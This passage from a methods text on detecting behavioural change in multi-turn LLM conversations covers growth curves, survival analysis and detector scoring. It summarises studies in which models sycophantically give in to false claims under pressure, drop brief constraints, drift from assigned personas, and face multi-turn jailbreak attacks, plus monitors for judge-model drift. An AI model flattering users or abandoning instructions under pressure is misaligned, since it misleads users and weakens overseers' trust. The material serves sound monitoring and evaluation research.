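$$\text{slope at } t = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\Phi\big(\kappa(t - \tau)\big),$$

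where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and a larger $\kappa$ means a sharper bend. Now suppose instead that every slope changes abruptly, at knots that vary normally around turn $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$. The average slope is then $\beta_1 + \beta_2\,\Phi((t-\mu)/s)$, which is the same formula with $\kappa = 1/s$. The average alone can't tell abrupt changes at scattered turns from one gradual change that every conversation shares.

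Burger and colleagues applied their model to virus levels in 46 HIV patients, which fell steeply after treatment began and then flattened. In separate fits, the bend ranged from 0.25 to 2.45 months. The curve for a "typical" patient, computed from average parameters, began to level off while the average over patients was still falling.

The variance between conversations at each turn helps distinguish sudden jumps from gradual change. Jumps at different turns add variance while some conversations have jumped and others have not. A gradual rise shared by all conversations adds none, while individual differences in slope make the variance grow until the end. The analyst can also fit a step and a line to each conversation, then compare the two models by their total BIC scores.

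A step in the average is easier to interpret, because many conversations must have changed at the same turn. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave models a research brief with fixed constraints, such as a budget, then repeatedly asked for a more novel or ambitious proposal. A judge rated how well the proposals respected the constraints at each of the first five turns, in 38 conversations per model. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 88% of the total fall in adherence came at turn 2, the first turn under pressure. The complexity of proposals, averaged over Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4, jumped by 1.13 points at turn 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, then climbed another 0.51 by turn 5. A straight line fitted to either score would have missed the sudden change at turn 2.

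### Binary scores, correlated errors and trajectory groups

A straight line eventually predicts probabilities above 1, so binary scores need a *link function* that keeps them in range. The usual choice is the logit:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_{it}=1)}{1-P(y_{it}=1)} = (\beta_0 + b_{0i}) + (\beta_1 + b_{1i})\,t.$$

With $\beta_0 = -3$ and $\beta_1 = 0.15$, the chance of unsupported agreement in a typical conversation rises from about 5% at the start to 50% at turn 20. Averaging across conversations is misleading here too, because it understates the slope. If levels vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 2 on the logit scale, a regression that ignores this variation will give a slope of only about 0.10.

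Random effects can also represent test items. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses a logistic model with a random intercept for each item to compare single-turn with multi-turn tests of sycophancy. Multi-turn pressure raised sycophancy in the tested models' reasoning on the PathVQA question set and lowered it on the others. The logistic model has no slope over turns, so it can't show when in a conversation the difference arises.

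Correlated errors make slopes look more certain than they are. If 60% of any deviation carries over to the next turn, the true standard error of a slope over 20 turns is about 1.7 times the estimate from an ordinary fit. Including the carry-over in the error term corrects this, but in short conversations it may be hard to distinguish a random slope from a slowly fading deviation.

Conversations sometimes fall into distinct groups. If 70% are stable and 30% rise by 0.2 per turn, the average slope is 0.06, which describes neither group. A *growth mixture model* gives each group its own average curve and estimates each conversation's probability of belonging to each group. The version in *Detecting Multiple Random Changepoints in Bayesian Piecewise Growth Mixture Models* (2017) lets groups differ in their levels, slopes and knots, and estimates the number of knots. As with hidden states, the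 fitted model may include spurious groups, for instance because the distribution is skewed. Fitting the model to data simulated from a single group is a useful check.

### Persona drift in 1,200 conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used growth curves to compare ways of keeping a model in character. One model played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend, played by another model, about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, which the paper calls turns, with 14 from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3 in the latest segment. The ratings add up to a score from 0 to 54 at each of seven checkpoints, and a falling score means the persona is fading.

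The experiment covered four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B), two symptom levels and six conditions, with 25 conversations for each combination. The control condition had no intervention. Two conditions repeated the full persona description, either on a fixed schedule after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6 or whenever the score had drifted far enough. Two more used a short reminder to stay in character, with the same two timing rules. In the sixth, also triggered by drift, a monitoring model wrote an instruction specific to the symptoms that had changed.

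Leins and colleagues compared five candidate curves on the control conversations to choose a form. The best had a knot at checkpoint 2. A straight line was 182 BIC points worse, and the next best, a logarithmic curve, was 13 points worse. They had placed the knot at checkpoint 2 because it was the last checkpoint before an intervention could take effect. The fit therefore shows that the decline slowed, but it doesn't establish a change point there, and a smoothly slowing decline fits almost as well.

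In the control condition, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. After the knot it fell by 2.39 points per checkpoint, which implies that roughly 8 of the 20 points were lost between the first two checkpoints. Every intervention slowed the later decline:

| Condition | Change per checkpoint after the knot | Reduction in decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −2.39 | | 7.6 |
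| Short reminder, fixed schedule | −1.86 | 22% | 10.9 |
| Short reminder, triggered by drift | −1.74 | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | −1.56 | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona, triggered by drift | −1.47 | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific instruction, triggered by drift | −0.32 | 87% | 18.9 |

The 87% probably overstates the benefit. The monitoring model had access to the same symptom ratings that determined the outcome, so it may have taught the student to score well on those items without making the persona more faithful. The condition also made several changes at once, including adding an extra model and access to the recent conversation. The four judges agreed closely, but they could still have measured the persona incorrectly.

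Triggering by drift did not clearly beat the fixed schedule. The difference in slope was 0.11 points per checkpoint, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.29. Leins and colleagues point out that a trigger has to wait for drift to build up, while a schedule can act beforehand. The trigger was also not selective, because nearly every conversation drifted. It acted when the score was about 4.3 points away from its value at checkpoint 1, and the average control conversation had already moved nearly twice that far by checkpoint 2. With fixed wording, the trigger typically acted at four or five of the five opportunities, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

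An intervention's effect was also brief, because the added text was in the model's context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points between checkpoints when there was no intervention and hardly changed when there was one. A single slope after the knot averages over this alternating pattern.

Some of the fits were *singular*, meaning that the data could not support a separate estimate of every random effect. The average slopes hardly changed under simpler models, so the comparison between conditions is probably safe. Flagging individual conversations is less reliable because it depends on the variances of those random effects.

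The continued decline doesn't necessarily contradict the stable level that Dongre and colleagues reported, because the two studies measured different things. Dongre and colleagues tracked the gap to a reference model, whereas Leins and colleagues compared each conversation with its own beginning. Leins and colleagues also suggest that in goal-oriented tasks the other speaker's requests keep reminding the model of its goal, which the friend's questions did not do. The decline also couldn't have continued for long, because at 2.39 points per checkpoint, a score of 7.6 would reach zero after about three more checkpoints.

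### Time to first failure

Some tests stop at the first failure, so the turn at which that happens is the main result. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for data such as time to death, handles this kind of outcome. Let $T_i$ be the turn of the first failure in conversation $i$. The *hazard* is the chance of failing at turn $t$ after getting that far without failing, and the survival function is the chance of getting past turn $t$:

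$$h(t) = P(T_i = t \mid T_i \ge t), \qquad S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(u)\big).$$

A conversation that ends without a failure is *censored*. Its failure time is unknown, but it must be later than the last turn. The *Kaplan–Meier* estimate uses this partial information by estimating the hazard at each turn from the conversations still running:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{u \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_u}{n_u}\right),$$

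where $n_u$ conversations reach turn $u$ without failing and $d_u$ of them fail there. Suppose 2 of 10 conversations fail at turn 5, four users leave after turn 8, and one of the remaining four conversations fails at turn 10. The estimated survival is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, so 40% fail by turn 10. Counting the four departures as successes would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 50%.

The sycophancy tests by Tang and colleagues show how hazards differ from cumulative rates. Each model faced 100 false claims for up to 25 turns.

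| Turns | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, collapses | 25 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| As a share of those still holding | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, collapses | 42 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| As a share of those still holding | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |

The hazard mostly falls over the turns, although the cumulative rate can only rise. The hazard can fall because the easy cases drop out first, even if a model that has held out for 15 turns has become no harder to sway. Suppose half the claims have a hazard of 20% at every turn and the other half 2%. The pooled hazard is 11% at turn 1 and only 4% at turn 11, even though the hazard for each claim stays the same.

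In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard, so that their success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. Later fits suggested that the hazard falls during a task, and Ord revised the claim. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce many of these falling curves, so the curves can't establish whether the hazard falls during a task.

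Repeated runs of the same claim can show whether the hazard changes within conversations. If each claim has its own constant hazard and its runs are independent, the chance that two runs both survive $t$ turns equals the chance that one run survives $2t$ turns. In the example, both chances are 34% for $t = 10$. If two runs both survive $t$ turns less often than one run survives $2t$, the hazard falls within conversations. If they do so more often, it rises. Zhao's agent data contain only the final outcomes of tasks of different lengths, so applying this test to them also requires the first steps of a long task to be as hard as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments, models did worse on the same first steps when Zhao asked for twice as many steps. A test that records the turn of each failure doesn't need to compare tasks of different lengths.

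### What raises the hazard

A *discrete-time hazard model* relates the hazard to features of the conversation. The analyst makes one row of data for each turn up to the failure or the end, marks whether the failure came at that turn, and fits a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + x_{it}^{\top}\beta.$$

The terms $\alpha_t$ let the baseline hazard take any shape, and $x_{it}$ can include the user's latest message.

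Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted this model to a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an LLM either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the episode and counted as a failure. Eight LLMs played 84,540 episodes and failed in 14,025, or 17%. About 6% of episodes ended at the first step.

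Telling the model to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of failing at any given step by 8.65. If an adult persona has a hazard of 0.5% per step, the child persona's hazard is 4.2%, and the chance of failing within 20 steps rises from about 10% to 57%. However, a model that plays an impatient child and takes the marshmallow may be following its instructions well, so this result is weak evidence about lapses in ordinary use. Requiring the model to question itself before acting raised the odds of failure by 10%.

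GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose both early and late. The pooled regression can't fit all three shapes because it assumes that the models' odds differ only by a constant factor. A separate baseline for each model would describe them better.

### When effects change with time

The Cox model, the best-known regression in survival analysis, makes a similar assumption. It multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the features:

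$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta^{\top} x_{it}).$$

Under this *proportional-hazards* assumption, a feature that doubles the risk at turn 2 also doubles it at turn 8. In an *accelerated failure time* (AFT) model, a feature instead multiplies the time to failure by a constant factor.

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) compared the two on nine language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. After answering a question correctly, a model faced up to eight challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a false claim of expertise. The first wrong answer counted as the failure, and conversations without one were censored after eight rounds. The data contained 36,951 turns. The main features were embedding distances, including the distance between consecutive user messages and the running total of those distances.

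The distance between messages violated the proportional-hazards assumption ($p = 0.03$), so its effect changed over the conversation. The Cox and AFT models ranked conversations by risk about equally well, but Li and colleagues found that the Cox model's predicted probabilities were much less accurate by round 8. Their average squared error was 0.45, compared with 0.03 for the AFT model and 0.25 for guessing 50% every time.

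That comparison probably overstates how well the AFT model performs, because the model uses summaries of each whole conversation, including its total distance. The total grows for as long as a conversation survives, so if the summary stops at the failure, a large total simply means that the conversation lasted longer. Li and colleagues cite the AFT model as confirmation that a large total protects against failure, but the same problem casts doubt on that finding. Elsewhere they describe the quarter of conversations with the largest totals as the high-risk group, which failed after a median of 4.2 rounds.

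A sudden jump between user messages raised the risk in both models, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o in the Cox model. But the challenges came from eight fixed templates, so the distance between messages partly reflects which challenge the user made. Including the type of challenge in the regression would help separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues also turned the AFT model into a monitor that estimates the chance of a failure within the next two turns, $1 - \hat S(t+2)/\hat S(t)$. On 140 test conversations, it raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. If only 1% of conversations failed, which might be closer to ordinary use, about 4% of the flagged conversations would be real failures.

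When an effect changes with time, the analyst can also keep the discrete-time model and add the product of the feature and the turn number as a predictor. The odds ratio can then grow or shrink as the conversation goes on.

### Conversations that end because of the behavior

Both growth curves and survival models can give misleading results when the behavior determines how long a conversation lasts. Suppose half of the conversations hold a strength score of 4, while the other half start at 4, lose 0.5 per turn and stop on reaching 0 at turn 9. The average of the available scores falls to 2 at turn 9, then jumps back to 4 at turn 10 because only the stable conversations are left, even though no conversation has recovered.

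In the marshmallow test, for example, some agents could see how many of their peers had already taken the reward. This count can never fall for any one agent, but its average over the remaining agents sometimes fell, because agents who had seen many peers take the reward were more likely to take it themselves and leave the group.

A growth curve with random effects handles early endings better than a plain average does if the ending depends only on scores already in the data and the rest of the model is right. The first condition holds when a test stops at a recorded score of 0, but not when a user leaves because they are annoyed by something the score doesn't measure. Kaplan–Meier estimates also assume that users who leave would have had the same risk of failure as those who stay. In the earlier example with ten conversations, the estimated share failing by turn 10 was 40%, but the true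 share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the four conversations that users left would have failed by then.

*Joint models* estimate the scores and the time to the end of the conversation together. *Jointly modeling time-to-event and longitudinal data with individual-specific change points* (2024) does this for tumor size and the time until a cancer progresses. Each patient has a random level, two slopes and a change point, and the model assumes that, given these, the measurements and the time of progression are independent. For conversations, the same random slope could describe how fast the replies get worse and help predict how soon the user leaves. The independence assumption fails if a user leaves because of one terrible reply that the curve treats as noise.

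A joint model also gains little if the scores don't predict failure. Tang and colleagues found that falling scores did not reliably predict a later collapse. In a test, the simplest remedy is to continue each conversation for several turns after the first failure. The later scores show whether the model recovered, and every conversation contributes the same number of turns to the growth curve.

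## Checking detectors against human judgment

The running example has a known change point because its scores are invented. In a real transcript, people have to decide whether the behavior changed and where. Comparing the detector's output with their answers checks every step from the choice of score to the alarm threshold. A detector may correctly find a jump in a judge's ratings that no reader would call a change in behavior. It may also miss a change that every reader sees, because the ratings did not reflect it.

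### Collecting the labels

The readers need a written definition of the behavior. For unsupported agreement, it should specify what counts as a good reason to agree and how long the agreement must last to be a new regime. Trial runs expose gaps in the definition. Before Viranda and colleagues used a model to label sessions with their voice assistant, three people independently coded 60 sessions, discussed their disagreements and revised the coding manual. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether a model had completed the user's task and agreed on only 62% of the labels. Most of the disputed conversations contained no task, as when a user wrote "Hi" and the model offered to help. Adding a sentence to the definition about how to label such conversations would probably have settled many of the disagreements.

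Several people should then label each conversation independently, with "no change" as a possible answer. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2020) is a useful example. The study collected 37 real time series, on subjects such as oil prices and road safety, and had five people mark the abrupt changes in each. The annotators, all data scientists or machine-learning researchers, first practiced on series with known changes and had to repeat the practice if they did badly. The annotation tool hid names, dates and values so that annotators could not rely on their knowledge of events such as the 2008 financial crisis.

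These annotators marked plots, but people annotating a transcript should read the text, because marks on a plot of the scores can test only the detector, not the scores themselves. The analyst should also hide the model version and the detector's output from them.

Some studies show people a proposed label and ask them to check it. In *ConvoDrift*, three annotators corrected existing flags for changes of tone. Their agreement on the flags, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *TRACE* (2026), three raters confirmed or rejected proposed drift labels without seeing one another's verdicts, and 98.1% of the verdicts fell into one category. Checking is faster than labeling from scratch, but people tend to leave a plausible label alone, so high agreement doesn't show that they would have found the same changes without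 the proposed labels.

The set should include conversations without a change, and the readers shouldn't know which ones they are. *TRACE* included 46 drift-free records, and the raters confirmed all of them. Van den Burg and Williams secretly added five simulated series, one of which had no change. All five annotators left that one unmarked. In two of the other four, everyone marked the change to within three time steps. The hardest series had a repeating pattern, and two annotators saw no change in it. For transcripts, rewritten replies like those used to test a score can serve as similar controls.

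The analyst should keep every reader's marks instead of forcing a consensus. Van den Burg and Williams's annotators had trouble with changes that took several time steps, because it was unclear whether the transition was its own segment. If readers of the café conversation place the change anywhere from turn 9 to turn 14, the model may have given in gradually, and recording a single agreed turn would hide that.

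### Live labels and hindsight

A person who reads one turn at a time will often notice a change later than it began. In the running example, this reader might not report the change until turn 15 but, after reading to turn 20, would probably date it to turn 13. Hindsight can also lead a reader to date the change too early. If the café model says at turn 11 that the owner "may have a point about weekends", a reader who knows that the model gives in at turn 13 might date the change to turn 11, even though the remark seemed harmless at first.

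Labels made in hindsight are better for locating the change and for testing offline segmentation. Live labels show how soon a careful reader could have raised an alarm, which is a fairer standard for an online detector. The analyst can collect both by revealing the transcript turn by turn, recording when the reader first reports a change, and asking the reader to locate it again at the end. There seems to be no published measurement of how far hindsight shifts the labeled change point in conversations with language models, so studies should at least report which kind of label they used.

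### Scoring a detector against five readers

Suppose five people read the conversation behind the running example. One marks a change at turn 12, two at turn 13 and one at turn 15, and the fifth sees no change. Four of the five agree that a change occurred, and their marks have a median of 13 and a range of 12 to 15.

Let $T_k$ be the set of changes marked by reader $k$, $T^*$ all the changes that any of the $K$ readers marked, and $X$ the changes reported by the detector. Van den Burg and Williams define precision and recall as

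$$P = \frac{|\mathrm{TP}(T^*, X)|}{|X|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|\mathrm{TP}(T_k, X)|}{|T_k|}.$$

$\mathrm{TP}(T, X)$ contains the marks in $T$ that lie within a chosen tolerance of a reported change, and each reported change can match only one mark. For precision, a reported change counts as wrong only if no reader supports it, while recall gives every reader equal weight. Every set includes turn 1 as a trivial change point so that the formulas don't divide by zero when a reader or the detector finds no changes. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, combines precision and recall.

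The *covering score* compares segments instead of boundaries. For each of a reader's segments $A$, it finds the detector's segment $B$ with the greatest overlap, measured as the turns they share divided by the turns in either. It then averages these overlaps, weighted by segment length:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{A} |A| \max_{B} \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

*WindowDiff* slides a window along the transcript and measures the share of positions at which the reader and the detector mark different numbers of changes inside it. The window is usually half the average segment length. For a 20-turn conversation with two segments, it is five turns long and has 15 positions. If the reader marks a change at turn 15 and the detector reports it at turn 13, their counts differ at four of those positions, giving a WindowDiff of 0.27.

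The table shows scores for three possible outputs, with a tolerance of one turn. The second output is the segmentation result for the running example when the penalty is too low. Covering and WindowDiff are averages over the five readers.

| Detector's output | Precision | Recall | F1 | Covering | WindowDiff (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change at turn 13 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
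| Changes at turns 13, 15 and 19 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| No change | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The single change at turn 13 scores best on every measure, but second place depends on the measure. Three changes score better than none on F1 and covering, but worse on WindowDiff, which penalizes the extra changes more heavily. It makes sense to report at least two measures, together with the number of changes found. The last row also shows that F1 can be high even for a detector that never reports a change, which gets 0.75.

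Van den Burg and Williams used a tolerance of five time steps on series that averaged 328 observations. In a 20-turn conversation with a change at turn 13, the same tolerance would count any detection from turn 8 to turn 18 as correct, which is more than half the conversation. A tolerance of one or two turns is more sensible.

### Results on the human-labeled series

Van den Burg and Williams tested 13 methods and a baseline that never reports a change. They ran each method with its default settings, then with whichever settings scored best on each series. These are some of the averages for series with a single variable:

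| Method | F1, default | F1, best settings | Covering, default | Covering, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| PELT | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Kernel method | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Never reports a change | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With default settings, no method was significantly better than reporting no changes. Most series had few changes, which favors that baseline, and many methods probably reported too many. The best settings gave much higher scores, but finding them required human labels for the same series being tested. An analyst would have to choose the settings on one set of labeled conversations and test them on another.

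Van den Burg and Williams scored each annotator against the other four, and the median was about 0.9 for F1 and 0.8 for covering. A detector with an F1 of 0.89 is therefore close to the level of agreement among the annotators, and a much higher score would be hard to interpret.

Later work has changed the data and the labeling more than the scoring. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) applies the method to software performance measurements. It keeps the adjustment for several annotators, the trivial first change point and the tolerance of five. *ConvoDrift* and *TRACE* use conversations and records of AI systems at work, and people checked the labels instead of marking changes from scratch.

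### Delay and missed changes

These measures don't account for whether an online alarm came in time. In the worked example, an alarm at turn 15 has a delay of three turns for the first reader, two turns for the second and third, and none for the fourth. It is a false alarm for the fifth. An analyst can report the delay for each reader, or measure it from the median onset and note how many readers saw no change.

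An average delay is misleading without the number of missed changes. Suppose two detectors monitor the same ten conversations, each containing one change. Detector A catches nine of the changes, after 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6 turns. Detector B catches four, each after one turn. B's average delay is 1 turn and A's is 2.7, but B is no better at catching changes early, since both detectors catch four within one turn and A catches another four by the fourth turn. Reporting the share of changes caught within one, two, four and eight turns avoids this problem, provided the detectors have similar false-alarm rates.

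### When agreement is hard to read

If most conversations contain no change, two readers can agree nearly all the time and still disagree about the changes. Suppose each of them flags 5 of 100 conversations, but only one conversation appears on both lists. They agree on 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both flagged conversations at random at their own rates. Here $p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is only 0.16. If each reader had flagged half the conversations, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

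The same thing happened in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), where three language models judged how an agent's behavior related to its task. They agreed 92.4% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.045. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.921. *TRACE* treats kappa as a cautious lower limit in such cases and relies mainly on raw agreement. However, raw agreement can hide disagreement about the flagged conversations, which matters most. In the example with 100 conversations, each reader confirmed only one of the other's five flags. An analyst should also report how often readers confirm each other's flags, and deliberately include enough changed conversations to estimate that rate well.

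### Judges that agree with one another

High agreement among judge models doesn't show that people would agree with them, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The four judges in Leins and colleagues' persona study had a reliability of 0.973, which measures only how well the models agreed with each other. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* also doesn't report how well its judges agree with people, and it describes its labels as exploratory.

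In the study by Viranda and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini matched the human labels fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.70, but it was much worse at spotting drift. In a blinded check of 12 sessions, people flagged 30 replies as off-protocol, while the model flagged only 15 of these and no others. A detector using the model's labels would measure only half the true rate and could easily raise its alarm late. The model also listed the start and end of each episode separately, and these lists often conflicted with its labels for individual replies. Asking a judge model when a change began can therefore give a different answer from asking it to score every turn.

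Disagreement between human readers limits what such a comparison can show. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the model judge's labels agreed with one reader 52% of the time and with the other 39%. With only one reader, the judge's apparent quality would have depended on who that reader was.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) turned yes-or-no tests of sycophancy into ratings from 1 to 5, the kind of graded score that a detector needs. The ratings covered three dimensions: emotional validation, vague or indirect advice, and acceptance of the user's framing. Against expert labels, the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.79 on every dimension. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, with ties counted as half.

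A score like that can rank replies usefully but still be slow to detect a change. If the ratings are roughly normal with equal spread, an area of 0.79 means the mean ratings of the two kinds of reply are 1.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.8 in the running example. The information per turn falls from 4 nats to 0.65, and the minimum delay at an average run length of 1,000 turns rises from 1.7 turns to about 11. These figures are rough, because ratings may vary less within one conversation than across unrelated prompts.

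Cheng and colleagues also had people assess models' assumptions about users, such as that a user wanted reassurance. For 90 prompts, people chose among the assumptions a model ranked first, fifth and tenth. They picked the top one more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with 33% expected by chance, though the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. These choices test the assumptions, not the sycophancy ratings. Neither check tracked a conversation over time.

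Judge errors matter most for change detection when they vary over the course of a conversation. If a judge rates unsupported agreement one point too low on every turn, a two-point jump still shows up in its ratings, but a judge that becomes more lenient as the conversation gets friendlier can hide the jump. Analysts should therefore compare judge and human ratings separately for early and late turns.

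The way a judge labels turns can also create patterns in the labels. In Schessl's corpus, a model labeled turns in batches, with context passed from one batch to the next. Schessl notes that this may have made the labels more persistent, so a long run of identical labels could partly come from the judge. Rescoring some turns in random order would help check this.

### What users notice

People chatting with a model may notice fewer changes than readers asked to look for them. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people talk to Llama 3.1 8B for ten minutes in each of two sessions. Participants used the model's instructions to predict six of its traits, including empathy and sycophancy, and rated the same traits after the chat. Karny and colleagues compared these ratings with scores computed from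 the model's internal activations.

Participants did not see the activation scores in the first session. Chatting made their ratings less accurate when measured against those scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing character.

In the second session, some participants saw a chart of the model's traits at the start, and others saw one that updated after every message. Both groups' errors were smaller than the control group's by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The updating chart helped more than the fixed one. Only the control group became more confident in its ability to predict the model.

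Karny and colleagues compared users' ratings with internal measurements, not with human labels of the replies, so the results don't show that users simply failed to notice drift. One participant gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score was negative at every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, but they also describe the replies as supportive on the surface, so the participant may have judged the text correctly. Participants who saw a chart were also looking at the quantities used to grade them, though they had to combine these over a whole conversation and couldn't just copy one value. Nobody was asked *when* the behavior changed, so the study doesn't measure how long people take to detect a change.

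### Length and topic

A detector can agree with the labels for the wrong reason. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 conversations in which one model tried to lead another step by step into producing harmful content. They converted the messages to vectors, described each conversation's path through the vector space by features such as the path's total length, and trained classifiers on these features to predict whether the attack would succeed. The area under the ROC curve was 0.991.

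The classifiers relied mostly on conversation length. Conversations ended as soon as an attack succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, but always ran to the eight-turn limit when it failed. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because the total path length carried the same information. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the area under the curve fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They recommend reporting results with and without equalizing conversation lengths.

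That comparison also changed which attacks were in the data. Only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful attacks lasted six turns, and late successes may be harder to predict than early ones. This may explain some of the drop, although the near-perfect score clearly depended on length. The success labels also came from a single judge model.

Any test that stops at the first failure can have the same problem, which is another reason to continue such conversations past the failure. Analysts should also vary the turn at which the change occurs, because if every change comes at turn 13, a detector that always raises its alarm there will look perfect.

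Topic can mislead in the same way. If all the conversations where behavior changes are about personal problems and all the others are about code, a detector could succeed by recognizing the topic. A better test set includes conversations where only the topic changes, only the behavior changes, both change, and neither changes. A detector that raises alarms when only the topic changes is responding to the topic.

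### When the judge changes

Even a judge that people have checked can change later if its provider updates the model without notice. If an operator's average quality score then falls, either the product got worse or the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* tells these causes apart with *anchors*, a fixed set of replies that people have already rated. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. New users and product updates can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge.

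With the judge's score $y_i$ and the human rating $h_i$ both between 0 and 1, the monitor computes

$$g_i = \frac{y_i - h_i + 1}{2}, \qquad E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i (q_0 - g_i)\big).$$

Here $q_0$ is the average of $g_i$ for the original judge over all the anchors, and $\lambda_i$ is a bet chosen from past data. $E_n$ is an e-process that grows if the judge becomes stricter, and a second e-process with the sign reversed grows if the judge becomes more lenient. Because both compare the judge with its own starting point, a judge that has always been too generous doesn't trigger an alarm.

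A separate e-process monitors the product. It uses a cheap judge on every reply and the main judge on a sample. A guard window of $W$ replies then determines the verdict:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the product monitor, or no more than $W$ replies after it, the verdict is "judge". An anchor alarm alone has the same result.
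- If the product monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor doesn't follow within $W$ replies, the verdict is "system".

A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and can set off the product monitor first, so the window is needed to avoid a mistaken "system" verdict. A wider window prevents more of these errors but delays a "system" verdict. If the judge and the product both change, the verdict is normally "judge", and the operator has to fix the judge before trusting the product's scores again.

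The tests used separate 1,200-item streams of rated assistant replies and summaries. The main setup had 200 anchors and rescored one after every five items. At item 300, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The method returned the verdict "judge" in 60 of 60 runs on the replies and 50 of 60 on the summaries. All of these runs simulated the same version change. In two of the 60 successful reply runs, the alarm probably came before the change, since another comparison puts the detection rate at 97%.

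The median delay on the replies was 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores. With only 50 anchors, rescored every 20 items, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

The method did not wrongly attribute this version change to the product in any run, but that was an easy test because the product monitor detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. Telling the original judge to score more strictly was a harder test. The table shows how often the method attributed the drop in scores to the product in 120 runs. The product had also become worse in half of these runs.

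| Guard window | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The method worked better on the summaries because the stricter instructions lowered their scores more, so the anchor monitor reacted sooner. When only the product became worse, the method correctly identified this in 41 of 60 runs on the replies and 56 of 60 on the summaries. It wrongly attributed the change to the judge in two runs on each.

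On the same anchor scores, a rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged reply streams and 67% of the unchanged summary streams. The e-process raised a false alarm in 3% of each. A Page–Hinkley test with a calibrated threshold also raised few false alarms, but it detected the lenient version change in only 8% of runs on the replies and 40% on the summaries.

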